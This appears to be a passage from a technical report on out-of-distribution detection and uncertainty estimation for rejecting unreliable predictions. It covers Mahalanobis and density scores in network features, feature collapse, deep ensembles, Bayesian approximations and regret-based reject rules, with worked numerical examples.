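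Li and colleagues also describe how an accurate density can reflect distinctions that are irrelevant to the detection task. Suppose a data set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model captures the frequency of each breed. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, any given dog breed is a hundred times rarer than any given cat breed, so every dog looks more suspicious than every cat. A cruder model that captures only the frequencies of "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting aeroplanes.

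Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend the use of density. They prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if the OOD data are uniform, which sharpens Bishop's argument that a constant can stand in for the unknown OOD density. They attribute the failures to computing density in pixel coordinates. To test this, they trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier and computed likelihoods in that feature space.

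With CIFAR-10 as training data, the likelihoods reached an AUROC of 0.87 on similar OOD images and 0.92 on dissimilar ones. The best of six established detectors scored 0.91 and 0.93. With ImageNet-200, the likelihoods fell to 0.52 and 0.64, while the best established detectors reached 0.84 and 0.94. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

Järve and colleagues also tried simpler estimators on the same features. Kernel density estimation scored about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51, or chance, on ImageNet-200, as expected in so many dimensions. On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model clearly beat kernel density estimation, a Gaussian mixture and a single Gaussian, and Järve and colleagues conclude that better estimators detect better. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but they varied the fit within one kind of estimator, whereas Järve and colleagues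 compared different kinds, some of them very crude for the task. On ImageNet-200 even the single Gaussian beat the diffusion model's likelihoods, at 0.71 and 0.77. Someone choosing a density model for a rejector therefore cannot rely on its likelihood on held-out in-distribution data, and has to test it on examples of the inputs it should reject.

The proof about uniform OOD data does not specify the coordinates in which the data are uniform. Järve and colleagues conjecture that such coordinates always exist, but finding them requires some knowledge of what the OOD inputs will be.

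## Distance and density in the features of a trained network

Järve and colleagues estimated density in a classifier's features instead of in pixel coordinates. Most density-based rejectors for images also pass the image through a trained network and measure distance or density in its feature space, the space of vectors that the network computes in its second-to-last layer. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reduces the roughly 150,000 pixel values of a photograph to 2,048 features.

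Features are better coordinates than pixels for measuring distance and density. Shifting a photograph of a tabby cat by three pixels changes most of the values along its stripes, although the cat is the same. Training makes a classifier's features less sensitive to such changes. Features also suit a rejector because the last layer computes the class probabilities from them alone, so two inputs with the same features get the same prediction. Where feature space contains no training examples, the last layer is extrapolating.

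The drawback is that training shapes the features only to separate the training classes. Nothing in that task keeps foreign inputs away from them.

### The Mahalanobis score

The standard distance score on features treats each class as a bell-shaped cluster. One computes the mean μ_k of the training features for each class k, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread around those means. For an input with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

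D_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The score is the smallest of these distances over all classes, and the rejector withholds the prediction if it is too large.

Suppose a network has only two features. Cats centre on (0, 0) and dogs on (10, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation. An input at (3, 0) is an ordinary distance of 3 from the cat centre, and its score is 3²/2² = 2.25. An input at (0, 2) is only 2 away, but its score is 2²/0.5² = 16. About a third of cats score above 2.25, and only about one in 3,000 scores above 16.

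If the clusters are Gaussian, D_k is −2 times the log density of class k, plus a constant. A threshold on the Mahalanobis score is then a threshold on the density under the nearest class, so thresholding the score is a form of density-based rejection.

Dividing by the variance gives most weight to the directions in which the training features hardly vary. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested how much those directions contribute by recomputing the score with only the high-variance or only the low-variance directions. For one vision transformer, the low-variance directions alone gave the best detection. The number of directions needed varied by network, from a few to nearly all.

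### Relative distances, neighbours and vector length

The relative Mahalanobis score is the smallest value, over classes k, of D_k(z) − D_0(z), where the background distance D_0(z) is computed under a single Gaussian fitted to all training features regardless of class. Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio that uses the pooled training data in place of the unknown OOD distribution.

In the example, the pooled Gaussian has its centre at (5, 0), a variance of 29 in the first feature and a variance of 0.25 in the second. The subtraction changes which input looks most novel:

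| Features | Distance to nearest centre | Mahalanobis score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.11 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | −0.86 |

Under the relative score, the input at (0, 2) goes from most to least suspicious. It is unusual only in the second feature, which does not help to separate cats from dogs, so the two distances largely cancel. This helps if the second feature records the brightness of the photograph, but if it is the only feature in which a fox differs from a cat, the relative score discards the evidence.

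The nearest-neighbour score applies the distance r_k to features instead of raw inputs. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but the rejector has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

All of these scores also depend on the length of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, observed that the plain Mahalanobis score correlates strongly with this length, so it can miss OOD inputs with short feature vectors. They divide every vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, which also makes the features closer to Gaussian. They report that the resulting score beat nearest neighbours in every case they considered.

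Janiak and colleagues compared these scores on twelve image networks trained on ImageNet and tested on five OOD sets. They measured the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which this report calls the miss rate. The average miss rate was 52.7% for the network's top class probability, 40.1% for nearest neighbours, 37.2% for both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis score, and 36.0% for the plain score with normalised features.

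The choice of network affected the miss rate far more than the choice among these distance scores. The plain score's miss rate ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across the twelve networks, and networks that classified more accurately were not reliably better at detection. Normalising the features raised the miss rate of two networks, including the best one, which went from 25.3% to 28.2%. Janiak and colleagues found that the best amount of rescaling differed by network and by OOD set. Choosing it for each network from in-distribution data alone lowered the average miss rate only slightly, to 35.3%.

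### Feature collapse

A distance or density score can only detect differences that the features preserve. Suppose each input has two measurements, and the class depends only on the first. A network can classify perfectly with a single feature that copies the first measurement and drops the second. If the second measurement was always between 0 and 1 in training, an input where it equals 1,000 is far outside the training range. But if its first measurement matches that of a training example, both inputs have the same feature value and therefore the same score, so any threshold that accepts the training example also accepts this input.

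In feature collapse, a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. The usual training loss depends only on the predicted class probabilities, so merging two kinds of input does not increase it if they belong to the same class, or if one of them never appears in training.

Collapse can also leave foreign inputs away from the training examples. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found that the features of many foreign inputs gather around one point, away from the training classes. They trained LeNet, a small early image network, on handwritten digits and tracked its features for digits and for pictures of clothing. The two groups lay close together before training, but during training the digits moved away while the clothing stayed near the starting point.

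Huang and colleagues explain that each training step adjusts the weights to move the features of the training examples. The same adjustment moves another input's features only to the extent that they respond to the weights in a similar way, so the features of inputs unlike the training data hardly move from their starting point. Huang and colleagues therefore located this point by averaging the features of random noise, and used closeness to it as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

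The explanation also suggests that the most dangerous inputs are unfamiliar ones that resemble the training classes. A picture of a shirt shares little with a digit, so training on digits leaves its features mostly where they were, and a distance score can detect it. A dog shares fur, ears and legs with a cat, so training on cats also moves the features of dogs, which may end up in the same place as those of cats, where a distance score would miss them.

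### Networks that preserve distance

One remedy is to constrain the network so that inputs that are far apart keep different features. Formally, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the network f should satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

with constants K_L and K_U above zero. The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound keeps small changes of the input from causing large changes in the features, which would harm generalisation.

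Residual connections and spectral normalisation together can limit how much a layer shrinks or stretches the distances between inputs. A residual connection adds the layer's input x to its result g(x), so the layer outputs x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how far g can stretch distances. If g stretches no distance by more than a factor c, and c is below 1, then adding g(x) to x changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction c. The layer therefore multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

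The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer preserves at least half of every distance, but ten layers guarantee only about a thousandth. If c is 1 or more, the lower bound disappears. The preserved distances are also those between inputs, and for images, distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much the subjects differ. The constraint can therefore prevent complete collapse without placing a dog's features far from those of the cats.

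Three methods from 2020 and 2021 used such constraints. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) has an output layer that measures how close an input's features are to a centre for each class. A penalty during training keeps the features sensitive to the input. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) uses spectral normalisation and has a Gaussian process as its output layer, which makes its uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. DUQ and SNGP both require changing how the classifier is built and trained.

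Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance matrix for each. Together these form a Gaussian mixture, with each class weighted by how common it is.

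Low density means the prediction is unreliable for lack of data. Where density is high, the entropy of the class probabilities shows whether the input is ambiguous. This softmax entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. DUQ cannot distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones, because an ambiguous input between two class centres is also far from both. When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.937 for DUQ and 0.940 for SNGP.

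To test the constraint, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes artificial ones with more than one plausible label, and then measured the feature density of pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. This agrees with the theory, but the networks also differ in other ways, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that densities can overlap for reasons other than collapse.

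### Feature density and the amount of training data

If feature density measures a lack of data, it should rise as the training set grows. Softmax entropy should stay about the same if it measures ambiguity, since more data does not make an ambiguous digit clearer. Mukhoti and colleagues tested both predictions by training on subsets of different sizes and averaging the two quantities over the test set:

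| Training data | Average log density | Average softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.74 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.66 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | −1,279 | 0.83 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.32 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.23 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.27 |

Density rose with each increase in training data, while entropy rose and fell without a trend. Disagreement among networks trained on the same data is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement among five networks trained on each subset fell from 0.457 to 0.048 as the data grew. Its correlation with negative log density was 0.96, but this was calculated from only three pairs of averages, one for each training size.

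The rise reflects a change in the estimate, since the true density of a test image does not depend on how many training images someone collects. Each subset produced a different network with different features, and a larger subset gives a better fit. The enormous negative values for the smallest subsets probably arise because a Gaussian fitted in hundreds of dimensions to few examples per class has almost no variance in some directions, and the formula divides by that variance. The experiment therefore supports feature density as a sign of how much data the model had overall, but it does not test whether density identifies the particular inputs for which data are sparse.

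An experiment on choosing which images to label comes closer to testing that. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When they measured uncertainty by feature density, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. When they used softmax entropy, it never got above about 50%, because they kept adding ambiguous digits. Feature density from a VGG-16 did much worse than DDU, which suggests that the form of the network matters for more than detecting clothing.

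### What became of DDU, DUQ and SNGP

DUQ, SNGP and DDU are now mainly of historical interest, although the Gaussian fit that DDU is based on is still widely used. All three constrain how a network is trained, which is a serious handicap when the best features come from very large networks that few users could retrain. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on eight image networks and included none of the three. All 21 work on a network that is already trained. On the difficult new test set that the paper introduced, some version of the Mahalanobis score had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight networks.

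Results on ImageNet-O show how much more pretraining has contributed. This set contains images from outside the ImageNet classes, selected because a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified them. DDU with a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.594 on it in 2021. In the 2026 comparison, the best detector reached 0.795 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.934 with DINOv2, a large network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images.

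Building more elaborate density models into the classifier has not by itself made them perform better. PostNet learns a normalizing flow over the features of each class during training, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that it did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction on ImageNet and was among the worst methods at detecting inputs far from the training data.

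### Distinctions that the features lose

Li and colleagues argue that no score based on distance in feature space can be a sound out-of-distribution detector, because being far from the training data is not the same as coming from another distribution. Their experiments separate two causes of this mismatch. The network may not have learned features that distinguish the two distributions, or it may have learned them along with so many irrelevant features that a distance score cannot pick out the difference.

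The simplest experiment shows the first problem. A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. When the network was given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Separating cats from planes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs. This is a failure for a rejector, because every label the network can give a dog is wrong.

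A larger experiment measured the same problem in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images came from a set of textures, a set of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the ImageNet classes. Each combination of model and OOD set had its own oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images. A real detector would not have those OOD examples in advance. On the difficult sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate held-out in-distribution images from held-out OOD images.

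Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is somewhat too strong, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might separate some images that it does not. But if two inputs have identical features, no classifier or distance score based on those features can tell them apart.

### Relevant directions that nobody can know in advance

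The second problem arises even when the features distinguish OOD inputs from the training data. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, each with variance 1, and the OOD inputs differ from the training data only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature. A score that uses that feature alone has an AUROC above 0.99. The full Mahalanobis score adds up 500 squared deviations. For in-distribution inputs, this sum has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 32. The shift adds only 16 on average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

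Li and colleagues measured this loss in real networks. They used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation in the combined in-distribution and OOD features. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Discarding the other directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

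These gains depend on having the OOD images, and the right directions differed between OOD sets. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. The relative Mahalanobis score is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data, but on ImageNet-OOD it gave the transformers little or no improvement over the plain score.

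In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in networks for documents, text and other data. The signals were changes in a network's features when parts of the network were switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD examples detected OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without OOD examples closed the gap.

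The same work also shows that not every failure is evidence for Li and colleagues' argument. One test on scanned documents used memos as the unfamiliar class, even though the networks had been trained on memos and the detector had been fitted to data that included them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but these results were scored as errors. The Mahalanobis score on ordinary features had an AUROC of 0.555, which rose to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, compared with 0.985 for the classifier given examples of both kinds.

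### The reply from large pretraining

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a network trained to separate three classes does lose most other distinctions, but not every network does. A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images has had to represent far more than the classes of its final task, very likely including what separates dogs from cats. Whether its features suffice then has to be measured.

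Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best AUROC among their 21 detectors for each network and OOD set. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, it was 0.856 on ImageNet-OOD and 0.865 on NINCO, a set whose makers checked every image for objects from the ImageNet classes. With EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, it rose to 0.962 and 0.967. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best detector was chosen separately for each set, which requires OOD examples.

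Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, but attribute some of the gain to overlap between the pretraining data and the test images. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Networks trained on that collection, such as EVA02-L, have already seen such images with their labels, and their AUROC rises sharply even when their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet classes hardly changes. DINOv3, which has over 20 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but did not train on those labels, reached an AUROC of only 0.900 on ImageNet-OOD. On NINCO it reached 0.960, almost as high as EVA02-L, so overlap cannot account for all of the improvement.

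Li and colleagues also tested twelve networks of increasing size. For the largest, a DINOv2 network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size, but choosing the relevant directions removed much of the difference.

A detector with an error of around 5% can still be useful. A rejector that catches most foreign inputs prevents most of the errors they would cause, though without a guarantee for the rest. The argument of Li and colleagues is strongest against treating a good average on familiar benchmarks as such a guarantee, and the images collected by Rozumnyi and colleagues show why the average can't serve as one.

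Those 655 images come from ImageNet's own validation set. They carried ImageNet labels for years but show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. Since they had already passed human checks as members of a class, they are about as hard to detect as OOD images get. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the best of all 168 combinations of network and detector, DINOv3 with the relative Mahalanobis score on normalised features, still missed 64.4% of them. A ResNet-50 missed at least 80.2%, so better features helped.

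Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested whether the information was missing from the features or just unused. They used networks that match images with written labels, which can compare a picture with the names of foreign classes as well as ImageNet ones. The average miss rate of eight such networks was 77.8% without any foreign names. It fell to 58.6% with names that a language model proposed as close relatives of each ImageNet class, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the 522 foreign classes in the test set. The best network's miss rate with the correct names was 6.0%.

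These networks had therefore preserved most of the distinctions, and the detectors failed because they lacked information about which ones to use. This answers the first objection of Li and colleagues better than the second. Someone who knows what kinds of foreign input to expect can improve a detector more by building in that knowledge than by changing its distance formula.

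## Modelling the uncertainty of the prediction

The other approach to rejection estimates how far the target may lie from the prediction. This requires labels, whereas a density or distance score describes only the input. The estimate can reflect noise in the target that the inputs do not reveal, but it is less reliable in low-data regions, where the labels it needs are also missing.

### Estimating the noise

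Classifiers usually provide an estimate of the uncertainty of their predictions. A network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to get class probabilities. On inputs like the training data, the highest probability tends to be lower where classes overlap.

A regression model usually returns a single number with no indication of the spread around it. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, estimate the spread with a second regression. As in Chow's rule for squared error, the aim is to reject wherever the target's variance is above a threshold. The procedure has three steps:

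1. Fit a predictor f to labelled examples.
2. Square each residual, y − f(x), and fit a second regression that predicts the squared residual from x. Its output estimates the variance at x.
3. Apply the second regression to a further set of inputs, which need no labels, and set the threshold at the quantile that rejects the desired share of them.

Suppose the residuals near x = 2 are 2, −2, 1 and −1, and those near x = 7 are 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean squares are 2.5 and 0.13. With a threshold of 1, the model rejects inputs near 2 and accepts inputs near 7, even if the training inputs are equally dense in both places.

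Denis and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. When they used random forests to estimate both the prediction and its variance, rejecting half of the inputs halved the mean squared error on the rest. On a smaller data set about toxicity to fish, they used support vector machines for both estimates, and the error did not fall steadily as the model rejected more inputs. They suspected that the variance estimate was poor. When they kept the same predictor but estimated the variance with a random forest, the error fell as expected.

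The second regression can also fail because it uses the same training data as the first. A very flexible predictor can pass through every training point, which leaves residuals of zero and an estimated variance of zero everywhere. Computing the residuals on held-out examples avoids this, but it does not help in regions without examples. The nearest-neighbour version estimates the variance at x by averaging the squared residuals of the k nearest training examples, however far away they are. If the training inputs end at 10 and the residuals there are small, an input of 1,000 gets the same small variance. To prove how fast this version approaches the optimal rule, Denis and colleagues assume that the input density never falls below some positive minimum, which excludes low-data regions.

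*Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) extends the method to models that predict the target's whole distribution. It replaces the variance with the integral of F(u)(1 − F(u)) over all target values u, where F is the predicted cumulative distribution. For a normal distribution this integral equals σ/√π, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. The rankings can differ for other distributions, such as those with several peaks.

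### Averaging over models that fit the data

Residuals show the noise around one fitted model. They do not show whether another model that fits the data equally well would predict something else. Bayesian prediction takes this into account by averaging over models. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights w and uses the training data D to update it to a posterior, p(w|D). The prediction is then

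p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) · p(w|D) dw

If the plausible weights lead to different predictions at x, the averaged prediction is spread out.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the weights from the posterior itself. It is too slow for most networks but serves as a reference for faster methods. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent Gaussian variables and fits a mean and a variance for each. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time and treats the changing outputs as samples. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, often only those of the last layer.

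A deep ensemble is simpler. It averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained with different random starting weights and a different order of the examples. The spread of these predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods they survey.

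All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their spread reflects the randomness of training but not the variation that would come from collecting different data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates these two sources by also retraining networks on resampled data, and reports that training randomness appears to be the larger one, which helps explain why ensembles work well. However, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which compares methods for networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. It detects an unfamiliar input only if its members' predictions happen to differ there, which has to be tested. Members that have converged to similar solutions give a narrow spread even when they are all wrong.

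### Separating disagreement from noise

For a classifier, entropy measures how undecided a set of class probabilities is. With M ensemble members, or M samples from a posterior, it splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy estimates the aleatoric part and the disagreement estimates the epistemic part. Here are four cases with two members and two classes, in nats (entropy with natural logarithms):

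| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so a rejector that uses total entropy treats them alike. When the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), they favour different classes, and more data could show which is right. When both predict (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the two classes are equally likely. In the last row, the members agree on a fairly confident prediction. The epistemic part is zero there whether they agree because the data support the prediction or because they extrapolate in the same way.

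In regression, the variance splits in the same way. If two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part, the variance of the two means, is 4, for a total of 5.

### Rejecting by regret

A rejector can use the total uncertainty or only the epistemic part. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, work out when the epistemic part alone is the right choice. They compare the learned prediction with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true parameters θ of the model. Regret is the excess expected loss of the learned prediction over this ideal one. Since θ is unknown, they average over its posterior:

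E(x, D) = E[loss(y, H(x, D)) − loss(y, h(x, θ))]

Here H(x, D) is the Bayesian prediction, which minimises expected loss given the training data, and h(x, θ) is the ideal prediction. Suppose the penalty is the regret for an accepted prediction and a fixed amount δ for a rejection. Franc and Paplham prove that the best rule is to output H(x, D) if E(x, D) ≤ δ and reject otherwise.

The ideal predictor's loss does not depend on what the learner does, so the prediction with the lowest expected regret also has the lowest expected loss, H(x, D). Accepting an input then has an expected penalty of E(x, D) and rejecting it has a penalty of δ, so the rule selects the option with the smaller penalty.

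The formula for E depends on the loss. With squared error, E is the variance of the predicted means across the posterior. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, it is the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition. Researchers had used both measures for years, and the theorem justifies using them for rejection. Under the 0/1 loss, E is the average of the members' top probabilities minus the top probability in their averaged prediction. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, although the disagreement term is 0.063. Both members choose the same class, so finding out which one is right would not change the predicted class.

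### A worked example with ten training points

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a straight-line regression. The inputs follow N(0, 1), the target's mean is 0.5x + 1, and its noise variance is

v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)²

The learner is given v(x) but must estimate the slope and intercept from ten examples. One rule rejects if the total uncertainty is above 2, and the other rejects if the regret is above 1.

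The noise increases from left to right across the training data. The noise alone exceeds 2 for every x above about −1.1, so the total-uncertainty rule rejects at least 87% of inputs, including those in the middle, where training data are densest. The table below shows both rules for an average sample of ten, with assumed prior variances of 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for the slope, which Franc and Paplham use in a later experiment.

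| x | Noise variance | Regret | Total | Total-uncertainty rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 1.97 | accept | reject |
| −2 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 1.97 | accept | accept |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.21 | 2.87 | reject | accept |
| 2 | 4.10 | 0.55 | 4.65 | reject | accept |
| 4 | 5.86 | 1.46 | 7.32 | reject | reject |

At x = 0, the expected error is large, but knowing the true line would reduce it only slightly. At x = −4, far outside the training data, the line is poorly determined, but the noise is so low that the total stays just under the threshold. Individual decisions depend on the sample and the prior, especially where the total is 1.97.

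The better rule depends on what happens after a rejection. If every rejection has the same fixed loss, as in Chow's rule, the total-uncertainty rule minimises the expected loss. But suppose rejected cases go to an expert who predicts as well as anyone could and charges δ. The expert cannot remove the noise, so the expected loss is the aleatoric part plus δ for rejecting, and the aleatoric part plus the regret for predicting. The aleatoric part cancels, so rejecting is better only when the regret exceeds δ. For example, a hospital that sends cases with 50/50 outcomes to a specialist pays for the specialist's time, but the specialist cannot predict those outcomes better than chance.

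Franc and Paplham tested the rules on simulated cubic curves with the same noise. They measured the average regret on accepted inputs at every coverage, over 3,000 trials. The regret rule did best at every training size. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule was nearly as good, because most of the total uncertainty came from lack of data. As the training set grew, the total-uncertainty rule's results approached those of a rule based on noise alone. The theorem practically guaranteed that the regret rule would do best, since the learner had the correct model, prior and noise variance, and regret was also the measure of success. With a deep network, the regret has to be approximated, and Franc and Paplham leave that case to future work.

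### Growing confidence far from the data

Uncertainty estimates can fail where data are missing. One example is the ordinary classifier built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the top class probability of such a network approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

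A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and the logits are linear functions of the input within each one. An input that keeps moving along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits change at constant rates, and if the rates differ, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The top probability then approaches 1, as it did in the logistic regression with one input. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

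Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same constant, so the network still becomes overconfident, but further from the training data. A reject option based on the network's outputs cannot detect these inputs. In radial basis function networks, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs. All the bumps approach zero with distance, so the class probabilities become equal. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image can only be a limited distance from the training data.

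Hein and colleagues reduced the problem for images by also training the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that dominates the others far from the training data. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, another remedy is a 2020 method that makes only the last layer Bayesian. The gap between logits still grows with distance, but so does the uncertainty about that gap, so the averaged confidence can level off below 1.

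### Gaps between clusters of data

Several Bayesian approximations fail to increase uncertainty even in a gap between training points. Park and Blei (2024) show this with a toy regression in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*. They drew inputs from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and set the target to x³ plus noise. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, mean-field inference gave almost no uncertainty in the gap between the two input ranges. Two methods that multiply a layer's signals by random noise gave flat uncertainty across the gap. Park and Blei's own method, which adds more noise when a layer's inputs are improbable, increased the uncertainty there.

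Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already proved why such failures occur in networks with one hidden layer. In the standard version of Monte Carlo dropout, the variance of the output is

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input, wᵢ is the weight on hidden unit i, and b is a constant offset. Each squared ReLU is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so the sum is a convex curve. A convex curve never rises above the higher of its two endpoints. If the variance is 0.01 at both −2 and 2, it is therefore at most 0.01 everywhere between them. For mean-field inference, the corresponding limit is the sum of the two variances, 0.02. A different prior or a better optimiser cannot remove these limits.

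The approximations are at fault. When Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on data with two clusters, the uncertainty was clearly higher in the gap between them. It was also higher under exact inference for an infinitely wide network, which is equivalent to a Gaussian process and so has a variance that grows away from the data.

They then measured the practical harm with data on ship propulsion. Starting from five labelled examples, they added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the example whose prediction was most uncertain under the method being tested. Exact inference in the infinitely wide network reached an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the examples were chosen at random. Mean-field inference with one hidden layer reached 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The examples chosen using mean-field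 inference included none from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

The limits do not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to represent any continuous variance curve, but the deeper networks they fitted were still often overconfident by a factor of ten between clusters. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) found that deeper mean-field networks show more uncertainty in gaps, though not necessarily as much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The problem may not show up in standard tests. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference performed well on a standard set of regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on versions with a gap in the training data.

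Low uncertainty in a gap between training points can be correct. Suppose a straight-line regression has five training points at −1 and five at 1, with a noise variance of 1. The variance of the fitted line is 0.2 at the two clusters but only 0.1 at 0, where there are no data. This is correct if the true relation is a straight line, because the points on both sides determine the middle. How uncertain a model should be in a gap depends on how much the relation could bend there, which we cannot tell from the training inputs alone.

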